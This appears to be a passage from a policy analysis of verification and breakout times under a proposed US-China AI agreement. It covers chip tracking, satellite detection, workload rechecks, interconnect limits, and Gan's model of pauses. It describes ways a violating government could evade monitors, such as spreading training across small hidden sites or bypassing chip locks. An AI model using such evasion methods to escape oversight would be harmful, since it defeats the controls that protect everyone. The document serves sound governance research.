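The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of chips. If the world's chips were equal to 100 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s would be missing, and inspectors might never find some of them. The estimate also comes from the people who wrote the plan. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments would still have to trust each other's initial declarations.

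### An undeclared data centre

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is about 700 times the power used by the small centrifuge plant that Miller thought would be hard to notice. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft treaty similar to MIRI's, data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Intelligence services can probably also locate sites with around 10,000. The country's own authorities would have to find smaller sites, working with inspectors, which offers little assurance if the government itself is cheating.

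Satellites could spot a large AI data center during construction, before anyone had trained a model there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as independent verification, since public information about these sites is often incomplete.

However, a satellite image rarely shows what is inside a building. One with big transformers and rows of cooling units might be a cryptocurrency mine, or a cloud company's new site whose paperwork is late. Somebody has to go in and count the chips, so the detection delay includes the time needed to get permission to enter. If the host government can insist on a hearing first, an AI agreement would have the same weakness as the board's idea of going to the International Court.

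Scher and Thiergart would watch both buildings and chips, but they expect chips to be the more reliable signal. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and a developer can spread one training run over many sites so that no single building looks important. The supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor, and chips are closer to what the agreement is meant to control.

### A training run outside the audited sites

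Plan A would allow training only in audited clusters. This rule is the closest equivalent to the board's ban on national reactors, because inspectors could identify a violation without knowing what the model was for.

Inspectors would rarely see the training itself. From outside they might see chips, heat and a steady demand for power, but a weather model or inference could produce the same signs. An insider might report the run, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well. Otherwise the first clear evidence might be the finished model, which would be too late. In practice, the ban on outside training depends on the ban on outside chips, because inspectors who find a large unlicensed cluster don't need to prove that it was training anything.

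A large training run is harder to detect if it is spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of about 5,000 chips carrying out such a run together. Twenty of them would have 100,000 chips in total, but each would be half the size that intelligence services can probably find. Developers have little reason to split up runs while large ones are legal, but a government breaking a ban would have a strong reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

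The obvious remedy is a low limit on how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. MIRI's draft suggests the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. This would leave few places to hide a distributed run, but it would also cover university laboratories and small companies, some of which would break the limit through carelessness. The board did not have this problem, because nobody would build a uranium enrichment plant by accident. The lower the chip limit, the weaker a violation is as evidence of intent, and the more often inspectors would face the problem in the earlier example, where a small rise in false findings made each finding much less convincing.

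### Telling workloads apart

Most chips would be in monitored sites, where their presence is lawful. If new training is forbidden there too, inspectors have to work out whether the chips are training or serving customers, which is the kind of task the board most wanted to avoid. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a pause on new training early in the plan, with checks that chips are doing only inference.

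One approach is for the operator to keep a register of what every chip did, have inspectors check it, and show that the unaccounted-for chip time is too little for a forbidden run. Suppose inspectors can confirm 99 per cent of the register. At a site with 10,000 chips, the unconfirmed 1 per cent equals 100 chips running constantly, which may not matter much. At a site with a million chips, it equals 10,000. The IAEA has the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where even a small percentage of the plutonium is a large amount.

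Inspectors can check the register by running part of the work again and comparing the results. They don't need to repeat much of it. If they pick one record in 10,000 at random and the operator has falsified 50,000 records, the chance that they pick at least one false record is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design of this kind. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, the operator commits to the records in advance so it can't alter them later, and computers with no outside connection do the checking.

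A record that doesn't match is still only an anomaly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on two machines, for instance if they add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to set a threshold for suspicious differences, and honest sites would occasionally exceed it. Rechecking also needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak business or military secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

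Cruder methods reveal fewer secrets but also give inspectors less information. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measuring power use would be enough, since a government could disguise a training run. A later essay, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that totals, such as the share of compute that goes to training, are weak evidence of whether anyone is cheating.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the rest of the data centre. Answers to customers are mostly short texts, which fit through the slow link, but the adjustments that chips exchange during training are enormous. If the link carries 10 megabytes a second and a model has a trillion weights, sending one full set of adjustments at one byte per weight takes about 28 hours. A normal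 training run needs many thousands of these sets. Developers can compress the adjustments or send them less often, so the limit may only slow training rather than prevent it.

This lets an inspector check the equipment rather than how it is used. The inspector looks for a fast cable that should not be there and doesn't need to see any software. The board had a similar idea for licensed power reactors, which were to have no place where an operator could insert uranium. *Article VII* of the draft treaty would let inspectors impose such limits. An extra cable could still be an honest mistake, but its presence would be easier to agree on than a slight mismatch between two calculations.

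Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away, but Friedman points out that the plan's own assessment lists core work as not started or not on track. Until the equipment is ready, governments would have to rely mainly on counting chips, watching cables and switching off what they could not check.

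### Expelled inspectors and disabled monitors

An order for inspectors to leave would be the quickest of the candidate signals to notice and the hardest to misread. Other governments would know the same day, as they did when North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002. The expelling government might say that the inspectors were spying, and it might be right, since audits of data centres would give a rival many opportunities to spy. But an agreement could require the government to admit a replacement team within days, and refusing one would be a violation whatever the first team had done.

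A dead camera is a much more ambiguous signal. If an agreement covered 1,000 sites and each lost a monitor once a year through a power cut, a software update or a technician's mistake, there would be nearly three failures a day. Inspectors would notice each one within minutes, but other governments could not treat every one as the start of a breakout.

*Article VII* has a useful rule for this. Whenever inspectors cannot rule out that hardware is doing something forbidden, its owner has to switch it off, and the inspectors have to keep verifying that it stays off. If the same rule applied as soon as a monitor failed, an honest operator would lose some business until the repair. A site that stayed on without monitoring would be in violation, and nobody would have to settle why the monitor had failed. The rule would disrupt a hospital or bank that depended on the site, so governments would probably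 ask for a grace period, which a cheater could also use.

An expulsion would give other governments almost no information about how the chips were used afterward. It would resemble the seizure of one of the Authority's plants, except that the chips would need no rebuilding and could start a forbidden run the same day. The remaining warning time would depend on how long such a run takes.

### Which of Plan A's rules are activity-based

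Plan A combines several kinds of rule, and only some of them would give a signal like the board's.

| Rule | Type | What inspectors would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories ship AI chips only to licensed customers | Activity-based | A shipment to somebody else |
| AI chips stay in licensed data centres | Activity-based | Chips somewhere else |
| Training takes place only in audited clusters | Activity-based | A run elsewhere, or at least the chips for one |
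| No new training runs during a pause | Activity-based, but hard to observe | That a lawful site is training and not just serving customers |
| Models stay below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together | Based on a test result | That a model can do more than the ceiling allows |
| No training methods that governments agree are unsafe | Based on a judgement | That a method is dangerous enough to ban |

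The first three rules are about objects and places, and a violation would be fairly easy to explain to the public. The last two are about what a model can do or how a method works, which experts often disagree about.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reproduces the plan's own example of such a disagreement. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to let a model keep learning while it works. Research is public under Plan A, so others notice the breakthrough quickly. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because existing safety assessments assume that a model stops changing once it is in use. The two presidents "bargain and threaten", and China eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

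The critic objected that this is not a procedure at all. A member of the group that wrote the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome something better. The board left the same gap in 1946 when it didn't say who would move an activity to the dangerous list. Using the new method would not be a danger signal until governments agreed to ban it.

New training methods could also undermine the rules about chips. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, a group of chips below the limit may be enough to train one. Scher and colleagues concede that such advances could weaken their agreement, and Gan notes that Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification and AI treaties stresses quick detection and updating the rules as technology changes. But lowering the limit would suddenly put some owners of legal chips in violation,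 and for a while an unlicensed cluster would be weak evidence of danger.

### From a violation to a danger

In the discussion under the critique, its author compares nuclear deterrence with Plan A, which gives the United States and China the means to destroy each other's AI chips if the deal fails. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are on their way. The author argues that the AI equivalent of radar would be a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves".

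This is a strong objection if the signal has to show that a dangerous AI is about to appear. It is weaker if the signal only has to show that a government has broken the agreement, because 50,000 chips in an undeclared building are about as visible as anything the board had in mind. But other governments would still have to decide whether to respond with a protest, an embargo or an attack.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* tries to close the gap with a legal presumption. Unauthorised AI development above its limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to prove a motive, but the assumption could still be false. A secret mine would have been a sign of preparation for war because the Authority would have supplied uranium for peaceful uses. A government with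 secret chips, however, might want them for code-breaking or to help its own companies, and might not trust foreign auditors to see either kind of work. Plan A would remove some of these motives by letting companies train and sell models in licensed data centres, but it could not remove the military ones.

In 2021, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the 1946 plans with AI in mind. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside governments and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. That is a reason to prefer danger signals that governments can show to others. Satellite images of an unlicensed data centre, or the names of inspectors turned away at its gate, could persuade a sceptical parliament, but an intelligence agency's classified opinion of a model that nobody else has seen probably would not.

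Zaidi and Dafoe also describe 1944 to 1951 as an unusual period, when the shock of the bomb made governments consider proposals that would normally have looked naive. Rules strict enough to make an unlicensed cluster a clear signal would place heavy demands on governments and chip owners, who may not accept them until a similar shock occurs, and by then the most important chips might already be hidden.

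## How long would a breakout in AI training take?

A government with 100,000 H100s could finish a very large training run in about a month, while one with 10,000 would need most of a year. To get as much warning as the board wanted in 1946, an AI agreement would have to limit how many chips any government could seize or hide. These times are for training a new model, but training an existing one further could take only hours.

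### From operations to days

A government can break out openly, by expelling inspectors from its monitored data centres and starting a forbidden training run, or secretly, by training on hidden chips. Only a secret run can go undetected for long.

The end of a breakout is harder to define. It comes when the government has a model above an agreed danger level, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues use computation as a stand-in for ability and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in August 2025. Some other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set a ban, at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

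For any such level, the time needed is:

> training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In a large run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate uses an assumed rate of 400 trillion useful operations per second (4 × 10^14), about 40 per cent of the maximum. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

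| Total FLOP | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips that would need a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | About 80 |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | About 800 |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | About 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | About 80,000 |

If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, a full year's warning of an open breakout requires that no party has more than about 8,000 chips within reach. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit is about 80 chips. The limit therefore depends heavily on the danger level, which is the number people know least about.

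The assumed speed may be too low. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which implies roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip. That is two and a half times the speed assumed here, and a developer might reach it by using less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish the 10^26 run in less than two weeks, and the limit that gives a year's warning would be about 3,000 chips. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so negotiators would have to count chips in H100-equivalents.

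Published estimates of training compute for two models from 2025 fall between the first two rows of the table. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Training either model on 10,000 H100s would take around two weeks. The largest models of that year needed more compute.

### How many chips could a government use?

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, in specific large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could probably trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

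They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the breakout time would be 289 days at the smallest of these sites and 29 days at the largest. If other countries discover the smaller site three months into the run, they have about 200 days left, just enough for the six-month response in the first example of warning time. The larger site would finish in a month, so even discovering it on the first day would not leave enough time for that response.

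However, larger sites are easier to find before a run starts. One computer program for analysing satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

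### Better algorithms and existing models

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that initially takes 10^26 FLOP to train.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | Chips that would need a year |
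| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 96 days | 2,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 days | 32 days | 880 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1 day | 11 days | 290 |

After two years, an agreement meant to give a year's warning would have to account for sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, which satellites probably can't distinguish from ordinary buildings.

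Progress could also come in a single jump. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would reduce 289 days to 40, and other countries might not learn of it until later. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions worked, the threefold yearly gain would slow, but inspectors would have to monitor what researchers were thinking about, which is much harder than counting chips.

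A violator may be able to build on an existing model instead of training a new one. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new ones. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips could reach that limit in 42 minutes, 10,000 in 7 hours and 1,000 in about 3 days. Even 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach it in six months. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone could download the weights of many of them.

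It isn't clear whether 10^23 FLOP of further training could make any of those models dangerous, since that depends on how close the model already is to the danger level. If governments paused development just below that level, a violator would need very little further training. An existing model would shorten the breakout much as a usable stock of bomb material did in the 1946 calculation. If a model were already dangerous in ordinary use, the violator could run it with no further training.

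### Preparation and failed runs

The formula also leaves out work that lengthens a breakout. A government has to collect data, write and test the training code, find engineers and, if it is working in secret, build the site. Large training runs can fail and have to start again. Afterwards, the government has to check what the model can do and put it to use.

Suppose a government seizes 100,000 working chips, prepares for two weeks, abandons two runs halfway through, completes the third and tests the model for two weeks. The breakout then takes 86 days instead of 29. But a careful government would do most of the preparation before it seized anything, and could do much of that work in an ordinary office, so a cautious planner should not count on the extra two months.

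Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may make the breakout time too short. If governments scrapped the chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place because they want people to keep the benefits of current AI systems, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. The board made a similar compromise when it let the Authority run reactors.

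### Why a pause shortens the warning

A pause may become easier to break as the world installs more chips, even if nobody improves the algorithms. In November 2026 Gan published a mathematical model of this problem, in which a leading country and a follower both stop developing more capable AI, but either could secretly start again.

In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that stands still. At first, the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and has to rely on its own, much slower research.

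If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time is:

> catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's initial progress from diffusion to its initial progress from its own research. With *δ* at 0.13 and *u* at 3.9, the formula gives about 12 months. The full model also allows research to speed up as chips and AI systems improve.

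Companies keep installing chips during the pause to serve their customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although its visible lag has not changed.

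Gan defines the response window as breakout time minus the time the leader needs to restart. It is the longest that detection can take while still leaving the leader enough time to respond. Suppose inspectors aim to detect a violation within a year, which would be soon enough at the beginning. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their target, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

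### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

More inspectors could find a violation sooner, but they cost money. Gan asks when monitoring would become too expensive for the two countries to agree to. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race, 3.2 from advancing secretly if the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If inspectors catch the violator within the response window, the other country restarts and the violator gets only 1.0, as in an open race.

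A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a violation. A violator gets 1.0 if caught and 3.2 if not, so at that chance it can expect about 2.5, the same as from cooperating. The shorter the window, the more intensively inspectors have to search to reach 32 per cent. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring is worth paying for only if the window is at least 6.89 months. If the leader can restart immediately, the window falls below that in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

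| Cost of monitoring | Window needed | Last month of cooperation if restarting is immediate | Last month if restarting takes two months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Gan's main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | Never possible | Never possible |

Halving the cost extends cooperation by about 13 months, and a two-month delay in restarting shortens it by 8. Month 31.8 is also where Gan's calculation stops, because the example's 36-month pause would end before a later violator could catch up. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research can also extend cooperation, to month 25.5 in the main example, because it makes cooperating less risky and therefore worth more.

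Many governments would find a 32 per cent chance of timely detection unacceptable. By Gan's formula, if the chance were 90 per cent, each country would lose about 5.2 units on the first day, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. The agreement in the model therefore works because cheating brings no gain on average, even though a government that cheated would probably not be detected in time.

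### How far to trust month 18.9

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and Gan says no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and on strategic control. Different assumptions move the date a great deal:

- If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts until month 10.9.
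- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and cooperation is impossible from the start unless monitoring becomes cheaper.
- If the leader's own secret advance would also get faster as compute grows, and twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.
- If the countries believe a race would be as dangerous as it is elsewhere in the model, where it ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only between then and month 10.4.

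Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, though, a leader that waits out the full 36 months after the follower has started cheating still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. Being overtaken would therefore matter only if the follower gained something from its temporary lead, for example by using its better model for an attack. Another assumption is that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

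If compute grows while the best permitted model stays the same, a later violator can move faster. The direction of this effect is much better supported than the date. Since Plan A's pause would last five years, the effect is a serious problem for the plan under most of Gan's assumptions.

In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling if the countries capped their total compute. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. A cap would also limit the ordinary use of AI, so companies and their customers would probably resist it.

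The twelve months apply only to a weak follower, whose own research is about as productive as research done with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A leader that cheats doesn't have to catch up with anyone, so its breakout may be closer to the days or weeks taken by the training runs in the first table.

### Would checks in near real time be enough?

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic about short warnings. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been doing without revealing the details. In a stricter version, it could also block forbidden work.

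Aarne and Petrie ask whether either of two rival countries would gain by breaking an agreement first. Breaking it improves the violator's chance of winning the race but raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides. They conclude that if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and moving first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both countries in the agreement.

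A simplified version of the calculation counts the existing balance as 1 and both defeat and catastrophe as 0:

> value of breaking the agreement = (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning × value of winning

With a 75 per cent chance of winning, the result falls below 1 once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 11 per cent, which is close to their figure. With a 90 per cent chance, the risk has to exceed 26 per cent. So the agreement is much more stable if moving first brings only a small advantage.

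Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone, in which chips only report what they are doing, would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules themselves. With verification alone, a country that sees its rival cheat can start its own training run immediately. But if the chips are locked, a country that has secretly learned to bypass the locks can train freely while its rivals are still trying to unlock their own chips.

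Verification alone would be unstable and dangerous, however, if a country could win decisively, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone else had time to react. But with verification in near real time, the country might have to do either within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

A large training run would take long enough to give rivals some warning. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days even with 100,000 chips, so a rival that notices within an hour has lost almost no time. Further training of an existing model could give much less warning, since 10^23 FLOP takes the same chips only 42 minutes. The country would still need an unknown amount of time to turn its new model into a decisive advantage.

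The argument also assumes that the rival will decide quickly. Restarting a training run takes less time than organizing an embargo, but hourly reports from the chips won't help much if a government argues for a month about whether to restart. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But the processors can report only on the chips they are attached to, and hidden chips would not have them.

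### Would spreading the data centres restore the balance?

Governments could spread AI data centres across countries, as the board wanted to spread the Authority's plants. If one country seized the data centres on its territory, the response would be faster than under the 1946 plan, because the other host countries would already have working chips. They could start their own training runs within hours, without having to make metal parts or assemble bombs.

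But spreading the chips would not provide a year's warning. Limiting each country to 8,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would require about 2,500 host countries, and there are only about 200. If all 200 had equal shares, each would have about 100,000 chips and could complete the 10^26 run in a month, assuming each chip is as fast as an H100. If there were only five hosts, each would have about 4 million chips and could, on paper, finish in 17 hours. The total number of chips would have to fall too, just as the board wanted low stocks as well as balanced ones.

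Scher and colleagues would instead concentrate chips in fewer monitored facilities. These are easier to watch and disable, which they think helps deter a breakout. Countries could still keep a balance if each had an equal share of the chips in a few large sites. But a violator could more easily destroy a few large sites in a first strike, which could revive the race to rearm that Schelling feared.

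Model weights are harder to balance than chips because a thief can copy them without anyone noticing, whereas moving thousands of chips across a border takes lorries or aircraft. A country that seized a data centre holding the world's best model could keep a copy even after it returned the building. Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a model from a protected system may require breaking into only one device. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and close monitoring. Every host could also be given the same model, so that none would gain a new one by seizing a data centre, but the model could then be stolen from more places.

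A lead in AI may also grow and come to matter more, because better models can speed up the research that produces the next ones. A fixed lead in bombs, by contrast, mattered less as the arsenals grew. Gan's model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. The next table uses Gan's equations to show how far behind a rival would be if it followed the same path one month later.

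| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The delay is always one month, but the gap becomes about twelve times as large. Gan invented the scale and assumed the acceleration, so the exact figures mean little. But if AI does speed up its own development, equal numbers of chips would protect a country only if it responded almost immediately.

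### Joint projects and chips that need permission

Aarne and Petrie list several ways to keep countries roughly equal, including caps on each country's data-centre compute, shared access to the leading models, and a single international project for all frontier development. The joint project is the most like the Authority, and they call it a significant political ask. Their brief description does not cover what would happen if a host country seized the project's data centre. They also suggest that countries might deliberately divide the chip supply chain so that no single state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. A violator could then still use the chips it had seized, but would have difficulty adding to them.

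The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on other countries to put pressure on a member that openly breaks the rules. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's AI development by other means. Sanctions would take months to have much effect, which is longer than a training run on 100,000 chips would take.

An operating licence could work faster. Aarne and Petrie describe one arrangement in which chips stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission, and each bloc of countries can withhold permission from the others' chips. The Authority would have had no comparable way to switch off a reactor after soldiers had thrown out its staff.

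The licences would have to be very short. With a week left on their licences, 100,000 seized chips could still complete 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the stricter proposed limits. Keeping them below 10^24 FLOP would require licences that last no more than about seven hours. An ordinary network failure might then shut down an honest country's data centres. Each bloc would also have to trust its rivals not to switch off its computers during an unrelated quarrel, and a government that feared this would have a reason to keep a few thousand unlicensed chips in reserve.
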